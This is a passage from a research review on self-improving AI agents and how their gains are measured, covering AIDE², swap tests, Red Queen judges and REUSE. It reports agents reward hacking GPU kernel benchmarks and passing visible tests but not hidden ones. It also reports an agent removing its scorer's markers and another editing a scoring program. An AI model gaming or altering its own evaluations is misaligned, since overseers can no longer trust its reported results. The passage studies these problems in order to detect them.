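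In a smaller experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was random choice at the start. In every run, they soon arrived at a version of a well-known formula that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to agents with few children. The average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the agents' own rules and 0.53 with the human-designed rule. These differences could be due to chance, and they give no reason to think the agents had found a better way to search.

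### SWE-bench Verified wears out

All these results depend on the benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which it chose because its o3 model didn't solve them reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it left out.

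That comes to 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to raise the score without passing bad tasks.

The other reason was contamination. The tasks come from public code, which AI companies use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a setting, recalled from the software's later release notes, that the hidden tests required but the description didn't. Above a certain level, a higher score could just mean that a model had memorized more of the answers.

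This weakens the Darwin Gödel Machine's results less than we might expect. All four tasks that OpenAI uses to illustrate contamination are among the 200 in the Darwin search, but the model's weights never changed, so anything it had memorized was also available to the starting agent. Memorization could have inflated both the starting score of 20% and the final score of 50% without creating the difference between them. The faulty tests are a bigger problem for a search, because a harness can gain points by getting better at guessing what a faulty test requires, and o1 could read those tests.

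OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its public tasks in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from an audit that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, including some with tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

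## AIDE²: testing whether an improved agent is a better designer

The Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents for their skill at fixing bugs. Selecting them for their skill at AI research is a more direct way to get good designers, because designing a better agent is itself AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system, AIDE². They then made one of the improved agents the designer and compared it with a competent human-built designer, which the hyperagent experiments had not done.

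All five researchers work at Weco AI, which sells such agents. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes Weco's platform, which repeatedly writes and tests code for jobs ranging from fraud detection to speeding up GPU programs. Weco therefore has a commercial interest in good results, though it reports its most important test as inconclusive.

### Two nested loops

The inner agent receives a working program and a way to score it. It edits the program repeatedly, receives a public score after each attempt, and stops when it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the language model's tokens and the cost of running the programs. It then submits the version it selects as best.

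The outer loop does the same thing to the inner agent's own code:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier inner agents and their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far.
2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks, several times each, with the same budget for each task as every agent before it.
3. A scoring program grades the solutions on data that the inner agent didn't see while working.
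4. If the average grade beats the previous best, the rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

With T tasks, the selection rule is

g(a) = (1/T) · Σ rₜ(xₜ)

best agent so far = the agent with the highest g

where xₜ is the solution that agent a hands in for task t, and rₜ is that solution's score on the hidden data.

An inner agent might try a hundred versions of a program and submit the one with the luckiest public score. That luck doesn't raise its score on the hidden data, so the outer loop favours agents whose chosen programs also score well there. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't earn a higher grade by using more resources on each task, as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents probably did. But the outer loop uses the hidden scores for all its own choices, so the grade is still a development score and the winner's curse still applies to it.

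The tasks are of three kinds: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harness of an AI agent. The third is close to the outer agent's own job, much like the design task in the LessWrong plan's suite.

The language models' weights stay fixed, and only the harness changes. The inner agents run on Gemini 3 Flash, which did as well as more expensive models at these budgets. The outer agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7, because proposing a rewrite costs much less than testing one.

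The first inner agent was a stripped-down version of AIDE, an earlier Weco research agent. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. This outer agent did all the editing throughout the main run, and each accepted rewrite became the next inner agent. The run could therefore show that the loop produces better researchers, but it couldn't test the third condition, that higher-scoring systems are better designers.

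### The eight-day run

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days without human help, and the loop accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, which is higher than the 0.749 that Weco, the loop's designer, scored on the same tasks with its production agent. The loop accepted two rewrites in a second run and four in a third.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. A loop of 99 worthless proposals would accept 4.2 on average by luck, and these three runs averaged 4.3. The timing of the acceptances in the main run is more convincing. Lucky acceptances mostly come early, while the best score is still easy to beat. Luck would account for only about 1.4 acceptances in the last three quarters of a run, but the main run had five.

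Some of the seven may still have raised the grade only by chance. They raised it by an average of about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise.

The hidden data affected which rewrites the loop kept. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public score but not on the hidden one. The loop also rejected some well-regarded ideas from the literature. Having a language model compare solutions in pairs lowered the grade by 0.090. Majority voting between solutions never helped either. In its notes, the outer agent attributed this to cost, since the money spent on extra model calls could have paid for more attempts.

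### Four benchmarks from outside the search

The team tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the search. Here "Agent 47" and "Agent 85" are the rewrites that the loop accepted at those steps, and the margins are one standard error:

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.26 ± 0.21 |
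| Agent 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.80 ± 0.00 |
| Agent 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |
| Production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

ALE-Bench has optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench has old Kaggle competitions. In FML-Bench, agents try to improve the code of 18 research projects, on subjects such as privacy and causality. For WeatherBench 2, the agents rewrote the core of a physics-based weather model, and the score is the resulting gain in forecasting skill.

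The improved agents beat the starting agent on all four, so the second condition, that gains carry over to tasks outside the suite, holds up better here than in most of the earlier cases. They beat the production agent less consistently. Agent 85 is far ahead of it on the contest problems, but leads by only about one standard error on the Kaggle competitions and is level with it on the research projects.

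The production agent is a reasonable standard of comparison. It scored higher than six other research agents on FML-Bench, though the differences between the top agents were small compared with the noise. The team left out the agent built by the benchmark's developers because it wanted rivals developed independently of the benchmark.

The second half of the run brought less improvement than the grades suggest. Between Agent 47 and Agent 85, the contest score clearly improved, but the other three scores hardly changed. Contest-style problems were one of the three families in the search.

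Weather forecasting is the strongest test of transfer, because the search included nothing about weather or physics. Both improved agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three of their attempts. The starting agent and the production agent each found something comparable in one attempt at most. But this is only one task, and the agents differed in how reliably they found one good idea. The task also resembles the search tasks in an important way, since the agent still edits code to raise a score.

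The new harness also helped other language models. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in Agent 85 scored 1,858 on the contest problems, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 in the starting agent scored 1,796. This comparison somewhat overstates the new harness's advantage, because 48 of the starting agent's runs at this budget ended early when their prompts became too long for the model. On the Kaggle competitions, switching harnesses made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

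### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. Agent 85 spreads its effort over five strategies, which include cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and simple, robust designs. It usually chooses between them with a standard formula:

priority = average score so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of steps and nᵢ is the number spent on strategy i. After 50 steps, a strategy with 40 tries gets a bonus of 0.44 and one with 5 tries gets 1.25, so a neglected strategy eventually gets another chance. Every fifth step, the agent also takes its best solution and continues it under a different strategy.

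The outer loop always edits the best agent so far. Its rewrites removed this greedy rule from the inner agent, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the rule did worse than keeping an archive of agents. The outer agent couldn't make the same change to its own loop because people had fixed the outer rule in advance.

Another set of rewrites shortened the prompts. The starting agent put its entire history into every request, while Agent 85 included only a brief summary. If at least 15% of its programs had bugs, it also included up to three of the most common error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about one-seventh the length of the starting agent's on the Kaggle competitions and about one-fiftieth on the contest problems.

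Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget pays for more attempts. That can't explain all of the improvement, because Agent 85 also did better on FML-Bench, where runs had a limit of 100 steps instead of a spending limit. Five of the starting agent's runs on that benchmark ended early because their prompts were too long, which accounts for some of the difference.

Agent 85 also contains code that does nothing useful. One of its rules penalises solutions whose scores look too good, so that the agent doesn't pick one that was just lucky. When the team replayed the outside benchmark runs, the rule never changed which solution the agent picked. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the agent produce its gains.

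The most awkward change in Agent 85 is a patch for a fault in one task's hidden scoring program, which failed every test case whenever a single case failed. The team sees this as a good sign because the agent repaired a broken test instead of exploiting it. Chen and colleagues, whose study of how researchers test self-improving systems includes AIDE², count this as a compromised evaluation.

Both descriptions are fair. The patch probably made the score more accurate, but an agent that can repair the scoring program can also damage it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the markers its scoring program looked for. The patch may also have raised Agent 85's grade relative to earlier agents that took the test before the fault was fixed. The four outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

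### Less reward hacking

Selecting agents by their scores might produce agents that game scores. The team checked for this by having agents write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic in neural networks. The search hadn't included this kind of task.

Each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The team then used the kernel to train a real network and measured the speed again. It counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or lost more than half of that speedup.

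By this measure, the starting agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases, Agent 47 in 39%, Agent 85 in 32% and the production agent in 39%. The count fell from 21 cases to 12 over the run, and Agent 85 had three fewer than the production agent. Weco had announced the system in July with slightly different figures, which The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reported as a fall from 63% to 34%.

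The cause is unclear. One possibility is a sentence that the rewrites added to every request for code, with a reminder that the solution will be scored on a hidden test and an instruction to prefer approaches that generalise. The measure also can't distinguish kernels that exploit the speed test from legitimate ones that happen to suit the test better than they suit real training. A fall in either kind is useful, but only a fall in the first would mean that the agents cheat less.

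### The ignition test

A loop that reliably produces better researchers will speed up only if those researchers are also better at running the loop. Srikanth and colleagues check this with what they call the ignition test, which is a swap test in the sense used here.

The outer loop ran six more times, for 50 steps each. Every run began with Agent 47 as the agent to improve. Agent 47 was also the designer in three of the runs. In the other three, the designer was the production agent, which had produced Agent 47.

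The best grades averaged 0.780 with Agent 47 as designer and 0.782 with the production agent. Agent 47's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, and the production agent's after about 40. The team considers the comparison inconclusive.

With three runs on each side, the experiment could detect only a very large difference. The two averages would have to differ by about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team compared the final agents only by their development scores, because testing them all on the outside benchmarks would have cost too much.

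The agents may also have had little room left to improve. The original run finished at 0.778, so it and both groups ended within 0.004 of each other. If this kind of agent can't score much above 0.78 on these tasks, a better designer would reach the same limit and differ only in how quickly it got there.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a formal study of how systems become more capable, defines recursive gain as a successor's ability to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. Reaching the same grade in half the steps would count. But results vary between runs, so the definition requires comparing the successor and its producer at the same level of reliability, and three runs each are too few for that.

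Agent 47 had no measurable advantage as a designer, even though it was clearly better than the production agent at some kinds of research. It scored about 200 points more on the contest problems and did better on the Kaggle competitions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's results were similar, in that an agent's own score was a poor predictor of how good its descendants would be.

### Why a rising curve can't settle the question

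Chen and colleagues prove that, in a system that rewrites itself, a larger gain in each round than in the one before does not show that the designer is improving, because the designer and the system it works on change together.

In round one, the first designer works on the first system, and in round two, the second designer works on the second system. The second designer is never tested on the first system, so we can't tell whether a larger gain in round two came from a better designer or from a system that was easier to improve.

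Their example has two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any designer can add 0.1 to A or 0.8 to B. If an early designer works on A and a later one on B, the gain jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 although the designers are equally good. The opposite explanation fits the same observations:

| Explanation | Early designer on A (seen) | Early designer on B | Later designer on A | Later designer on B (seen) |
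|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The later designer is better | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The loop produces only the first and last columns of numbers, and both rows have the same values in those columns. Repeating the whole run a hundred times would make those values more precise but wouldn't produce any for the other columns. Comparing systems with equal scores doesn't help either, since A and B both score zero.

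The same problem applies to a curve that flattens. A designer's gains may shrink even while it improves steadily, because the system it works on is approaching the maximum score. A flattening curve is therefore evidence against the fourth condition, that each round yields enough to sustain the next, but it doesn't show that designers have stopped improving.

The proof assumes that the current system fully determines the designer. If different runs happened to pair the same system with different designers, those pairs would supply the missing numbers. Researchers can also create such pairs deliberately, most directly with a swap test.

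This weakens one piece of evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored roughly ten points higher when improved agents edited themselves. That comparison shows that letting the designer change helped over the whole run. But the two versions of the system soon had different agents to edit, so the comparison doesn't show that a late designer would beat an early one on the same agent.

### Running a fair swap test

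Even when two designers start from the same system, one may have an unfair advantage. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a study of robots and other machines that act in the world, points out that an improving system can keep its knowledge in different places, so the older version needs to be frozen wherever that knowledge is kept. If the designer has learned by changing its weights, researchers should compare it with an earlier copy of the weights. If it keeps notes or has rewritten its code or prompts, they should restore the earlier versions. The underlying model, tools and budget must stay the same.

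A second decision is whether the designers may collect their own data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes tests that give both designers the same data from tests that let each collect its own within the same limits. Giving both the same data shows which designer makes better use of experience. Letting each collect its own also measures how well it chooses useful experiments, which is a large part of research, but makes it harder to tell what caused an advantage.

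The survey also recommends trying both designers on several starting systems, since one designer might be better only at repairing a particular kind of fault. It recommends reporting each designer's absolute gain as well as the difference between them, because a designer can come out ahead without improving anything. If one designer makes a system 5 points worse and the other makes it 2 points worse, the second is ahead by 3 points.

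### How often researchers run one

Chen and colleagues counted how often studies report such tests. They searched arXiv, the main site for unpublished research papers in computer science, for records with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. By October 17, 2026 there were 173 such records, 106 of them added since the start of September. Removing surveys, purely theoretical work and papers without a working loop left 114 studies. In 90 of these, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

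| What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more full runs of the loop, each with an independent evaluation | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A matched swap test, among studies that claim a better designer | 4 of 26 (15%) |

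The difference between 90% and 60% comes mostly from studies that also used their test tasks to make choices, such as which version of the system to report. The low number of repeated runs is easier to excuse, because a full run can be expensive. But a single run can't show whether the loop would succeed again, and in AIDE² the number of accepted rewrites ranged from two to seven.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better designer, 23 report some related comparison, and the new method did better in 22 of those. Most of these comparisons don't test whether the improved agent is a better designer. Seven compared a loop whose designer could change with one whose designer was frozen, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and nine compared something else, such as two different methods. Another three started both designers from the same system but didn't state that the budgets were equal.

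The four matched swap tests had encouraging but mixed results:

- MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improvement procedure, gained 7.2 points with the updated procedure and 4.9 with the original.
- STOP's self-improved program was a better designer than the first version when it ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.
- Sivia, which learns to draw, did better with its learned way of updating a skill than with its initial one.
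- MASS, in which one model acts as worker, judge and optimiser, found that the second generation of the model was better than the first at improving workflows.

The result for MASS needs the most caution. AI judges rated its improved systems more highly, but its scores fell slightly on two benchmarks that check code by running it, from 37.5 to 35.2 on one and from 62.6 to 61.1 on the other. One of the outside judges had also generated the practice tasks.

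AIDE² also ran a matched swap test, but it isn't among the four because Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to have a better designer. Chen and colleagues don't count the hyperagents experiment as a matched swap test because, they say, it moved the task agent along with the meta agent. One version of the experiment did, but another moved only the meta agent, so the exclusion looks too strict.

### How reliable the count is

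An AI assistant did the first round of coding, reading each study in full and answering 30 questions about it. To check its work, a person answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of the 900 answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, sided with the person in 174 cases and with the assistant in three, so the assistant was wrong about 19% of the time.

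Before the third reader's review, Chen and colleagues used the disagreements to clarify their rules, and the assistant answered the affected questions again for all the studies. The final count uses the answers that the third reader settled for the sample, and mostly the assistant's revised answers for the other studies. Nobody individually checked most of those revised answers, so their error rate is unknown.

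The errors probably make the field look more careful than it is. Of the 22 studies in the checked sample that describe their own system as recursively self-improving, 45% evaluated it on tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% overall. Only 14% independently evaluated two or more runs, compared with 22% overall. These percentages are rough because the group is small.

The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because a second coder independently reviewed every study with a claim or comparison of this kind. The two coders agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. The search missed work that doesn't use the phrase, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the pattern was similar among 20 well-known projects from another survey. Eight claimed a better designer, and only STOP had run a matched swap test.

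In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers report that gains on the development score carried over only partly, or not at all, to an independent test. ECG-RSI, a system that improves a model for reading heart recordings, cut the model's error rate on the system's feedback data from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. The gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank each round, from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. The ECG-RSI team compared its changing designer with a frozen one but didn't run a swap test, so the shrinking gains could mean either that the designer was getting worse or that the model had less room to improve.

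## Tests that change as the systems improve

Several of the earlier searches stopped improving while their designers were still working. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the two designers in AIDE²'s ignition test may have tied because the tasks left little room for improvement. Possible responses are to make the test harder as the systems improve, to keep the same test but hide it from the designer, or to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. These methods help, but they all still need some right answers from outside the loop.

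### Why a search stalls

Selection works only while the scores separate better candidates from worse ones. Early in a search, candidates' true pass rates on a benchmark of 100 pass-or-fail tasks might average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, while chance moves each score by about 5 points. By the shrinkage formula, 80% of a candidate's lead over the average is real. After selection has improved the population, true pass rates might average 95% with a standard deviation of 1 point, while chance moves each score by about 2.2 points. Only 17% of a lead is then real, so the search is mostly picking lucky agents.

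When an AI judges the work, a search can reach the maximum score while the work is still poor. In one experiment on writing scientific papers, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) kept the same AI reviewer as the judge throughout. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the AI writer's test papers, far above the rate at which human reviewers had accepted real submissions. No writer could then score higher, even if its papers were better.

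### Tasks that the search invents

An older way around the ceiling is to have the program create new tasks as it runs. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue that a fixed task can't drive progress forever, even if the opponents keep getting stronger. A system could play Go against itself forever and never learn to write poetry, because the game stays the same. Jeff Clune was also a senior researcher on this project.

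An earlier method evolved mazes together with programs that solve them. A maze survived if at least one program could solve it, and a program survived if it could solve at least one maze. This rule discarded any maze slightly too hard for all the current programs, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little training, whereas POET keeps such tasks.

The program's tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. The program starts with flat ground and makes new courses by adding gaps, stumps and rough terrain. It keeps the courses that look learnable but not trivial, and trains a controller on each. From time to time it also tries the controllers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's controller if another one does better there.

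In a single run, POET generated and solved a wide range of courses. Controllers trained from scratch on some of the hard courses failed, and so did controllers trained on a series of courses that rose directly to the same difficulty. Moving controllers between courses was essential because a skill learned on one course was sometimes needed to solve another, and nobody could have planned the sequence of moves in advance.

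POET could vary the terrain only in ways people had provided for, and the task was always walking. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization. DiscoRL also did better with more varied environments, but people had made those environments.

No program can check a scientific paper the way a simulator can check whether a walker has crossed an obstacle course. A loop that writes papers therefore needs a judge, and the judge has to improve along with the writer.

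### A judge that the search can replace

The Red Queen method, from a team at Cambridge, NVIDIA, Flower Labs and two other institutions, improves the systems and their tests together. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species evolve against each other rather than towards a fixed standard. For example, faster predators lead to faster prey, which lead to still faster predators. Van Valen took the name from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay in the same place.

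A judge that changed freely would be useless, since a rising score might only mean that the judge had become more lenient. The method therefore changes the judge only at set checkpoints, and only if the replacement does better on a fixed set of examples that people have already judged. The team calls this set the anchor. For papers it consists of human-written submissions with the decision to accept or reject each one. One search goes like this:

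1. The search freezes one AI reviewer as the judge.
2. It creates and tests new versions of a program that contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit everything. It picks parents by the results of their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.
3. The judge accepts or rejects the papers from each new writer. Each new reviewer takes its own test, on the anchor.
4. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best cautious score on the anchor becomes the judge. The old judge wins ties.
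5. The search deletes every score that depended on the old judge. The new judge re-scores old work only when the search comes back to it.

The cautious score is a level that the reviewer's true accuracy exceeds with about 95% probability. A new reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 anchor papers has a cautious score of about 64%, while an old one that is right on 80 of 100 has a score of about 73%. The old reviewer therefore stays in use until the new one has more results.

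Deleting the scores matters because in a control run that kept them, a new judge barely changed the ranking of the agents, and replacements eventually stopped. Deletion also requires a lot of re-scoring, so the gaps between checkpoints double as the search goes on. This limits the total re-scoring to at most twice the number of evaluations in the search. If the judge could change after every evaluation, the re-scoring would grow with the square of that number.

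### Results against a fixed judge

The baseline in these experiments was the hyperagents system with the Huxley rule for choosing parents and evaluators that never changed:

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
| Programming (Polyglot) | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Papers accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers, four reviewers |
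| Proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three AI graders |
| Robot jumping | 0.306 | 0.365 | 30 trials |

Programming already has reliable tests, so the Red Queen search used an AI code reviewer there as an additional source of scores. It led by only two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, and the DeepSWE lead fell to one task when the agents could reason for longer. More interestingly, the baseline stopped finding better DeepSWE agents while the Red Queen search continued to improve. One reason may be that 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts shared by the programmer and the reviewer, so work on either role could help the other.

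The result for papers is larger but harder to interpret. All four reviewers accepted more papers from the Red Queen writer than from the baseline, and its average acceptance rate was already 38.8% when the two searches had cost about the same. But individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same 100 papers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. No human expert judged the papers.

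The robot experiment is closest to POET because it changed the tasks instead of the judge. It added larger and larger obstacles to the hyperagents' robot walking task. All five searches produced robots that could jump, which was the held-out task, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the same. People designed the obstacles, though, so this search didn't invent its own tasks.

The anchor limits how good the judge can get. The most accurate reviewer came from the baseline search and agreed with 88% of the human decisions. But it accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, so its accuracy on human papers didn't carry over to AI papers.

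The Red Queen search collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and about the same share of human-written ones, but its agreement with the human decisions fell to 80%. Nobody checked whether the AI-written papers were as good as the human-written ones, so the equal acceptance rates may not be right.

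In an informal explanation of the method, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues suggest using the anchor mainly as a guardrail, with richer goals on top. Someone still has to choose those goals. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's July 2026 announcement, the team stresses that the work is preliminary and that only longer searches can show how far it scales.

### Scores that no longer compare

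Scores given by different judges can't be compared directly. The most lenient reviewer accepted 86% of the best Red Queen writer's papers, while the strict one accepted 31%. If a search switched from the lenient reviewer to the strict one, its scores would drop sharply even though the writer hadn't changed, and the opposite switch would look like a large improvement.

Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed anchor makes results comparable across rounds only for the judges. We can compare every judge's accuracy on the same human papers, but the writers' scores from different rounds still come from different judges. To compare the writers, someone has to collect their papers afterwards and give them all to the same panel, as the Red Queen team did.

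### Judges that share errors

Using the same panel for everyone doesn't help if the panel has the same weaknesses as the judge that guided the search. Chen and colleagues describe the problem with a formula. Call the judge's bias the amount by which it overrates a system, and let λ be the share of that bias that the final auditor has too. On average,

audited gain − true gain = λ × (bias at the end − bias at the start)

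Suppose a search makes a writer 2 points better and also makes its papers longer. The judge gives longer papers higher scores, so its bias in the writer's favour rises from 1 point to 7. An auditor with no bias towards length (λ = 0) reports the true gain of 2 points. An auditor with half the judge's bias (λ = 0.5) reports 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points, and the judge itself (λ = 1) reports 8. Using new paper topics wouldn't change any of these numbers.

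The proof results may be an example. One of the three AI graders came from the same search as the Red Queen prover. That grader scored the prover about 0.9 points above a hand-built system, while the other two graders put them level, at 4.03 and 4.08. It also gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs, compared with 40% and 45% from the others. It may be more accurate, since it agreed with human grades more often than the other two did. But without human grades for these proofs, we can't separate greater accuracy from a bias it shares with the prover.

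Picking an auditor from a different model family doesn't guarantee that λ is zero. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a judge learned to accept certain wrong answers, and judges from other families accepted them too. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference without the bias, such as a program they can run, a panel of experts or a set of labelled examples.

### When visible scores rise and hidden ones don't

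Programming has references of this kind, but agents can usually see some of the tests they have to pass. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, measured how misleading the visible scores become. Agents based on three leading models repeatedly improved GPU programs and solutions to optimisation problems. The agents saw only the scores from a public set of tests, while the researchers also scored the results on more realistic hidden tests.

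In 73.8% of the GPU cases and 46.8% of the optimisation cases, the visible score rose but the hidden score didn't. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, so a longer search made the visible score less trustworthy. Asking the agents to criticise their own work lowered the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the GPU experiments. It had no consistent effect on the optimisation problems, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

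The study counts all these cases as reward hacking, but, as in AIDE²'s GPU test, some may be real improvements that suited only the visible tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It gave agents 30 large programming jobs, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combine the features. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones.

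In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Some agents had cheated, while others had written parts that worked separately but not together. A search that selects on visible tests would reward both. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

### What an accept-or-reject decision gives away

AIDE² avoided part of this problem by selecting on hidden grades. But every decision to accept or reject a change reveals a little about the hidden data, and a long search can exploit that. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule called REUSE to account for this leakage. Like the reusable holdout, REUSE limits what the designer can learn. The designer sees no scores, only which candidate, if any, was promoted.

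The designer's knowledge of the test is then just a list of past decisions, and we can count the possible lists. With K candidates per round and p promotions before round t, there are

C(t − 1, p) × K^p

of them, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with a promotion. Given any one list, the designer would propose the same candidates whatever tasks the test contained, so an ordinary significance test is valid. REUSE makes each test strict enough to cover all the lists at once. If α is the chance of even one false promotion in the whole search, each comparison may use up

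δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is 0.16% in the first round. By round 50, after three promotions, it has fallen to about one in 77 trillion.

That sounds prohibitive, but the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises much more slowly. It is roughly

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of test examples and d is how often the old and new systems get different results. With 10,000 examples and d = 10%, the detectable gain goes from 1.2 points in the first round to 2.6 in round 50.

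The team tried REUSE on a problem in which a small language model improved a program that predicts forest types. Each search lasted 200 rounds, and the team ran 30 searches for each rule. A promotion was false if the new program did no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results with a test of 2,000 examples:

| Rule for promotion | False promotions | Final gain in accuracy |
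|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 points |
| Keep a population of top scorers | 89 of about 430 | 6.72 |
| Ordinary 5% significance test | 4 of about 190 | 6.45 |
| Error budget split equally over all comparisons | 0 of about 40 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 0 of about 95 | 7.02 |

REUSE reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero. The equal split also prevented them, but it rejected so many real improvements that the search made little progress. REUSE probably did better because it allows a much larger chance of error in the early rounds, when big improvements are easiest to find.

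In this experiment, choosing the highest score produced as good a final program as REUSE did, despite all the false promotions. Most of those promotions must have done little harm, or later changes must have made up for it. But REUSE also produced a record of improvements that people could believe, which would matter more if each change were expensive or hard to undo.

Agent benchmarks are usually much smaller than this test. The DeepSWE search chose its agents on 57 tasks. REUSE uses part of each comparison's error allowance for a separate estimate of the size of the gain. If that part is half, as the formula for the detectable gain assumes, a first-round candidate whose results differed from the current agent's on 17 of the 57 tasks would have to win at least 16 of those 17. The guarantee also applies only to new examples of the same kind. REUSE is therefore a strong answer to the first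 condition, that the gain is real, but it doesn't address whether the gain carries over to other work.

### New training algorithms under a hidden evaluator

A test can also hide the final score completely and check work that is closer to designing AI. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten research projects, each with a working method for training or adjusting a model. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the method, guided by a quick, approximate score. It could submit only its code, which the team then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours. They measured the resulting model with an evaluator the agent never had access to.

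On the benchmark's scale, a model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. A new method that closes half the gap between the original method and a perfect result therefore scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original method, though often only slightly.

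These scores understate how well the agents did. On one task, a perfect score requires predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no model can do, so an agent that cut perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0 scored only 0.42.

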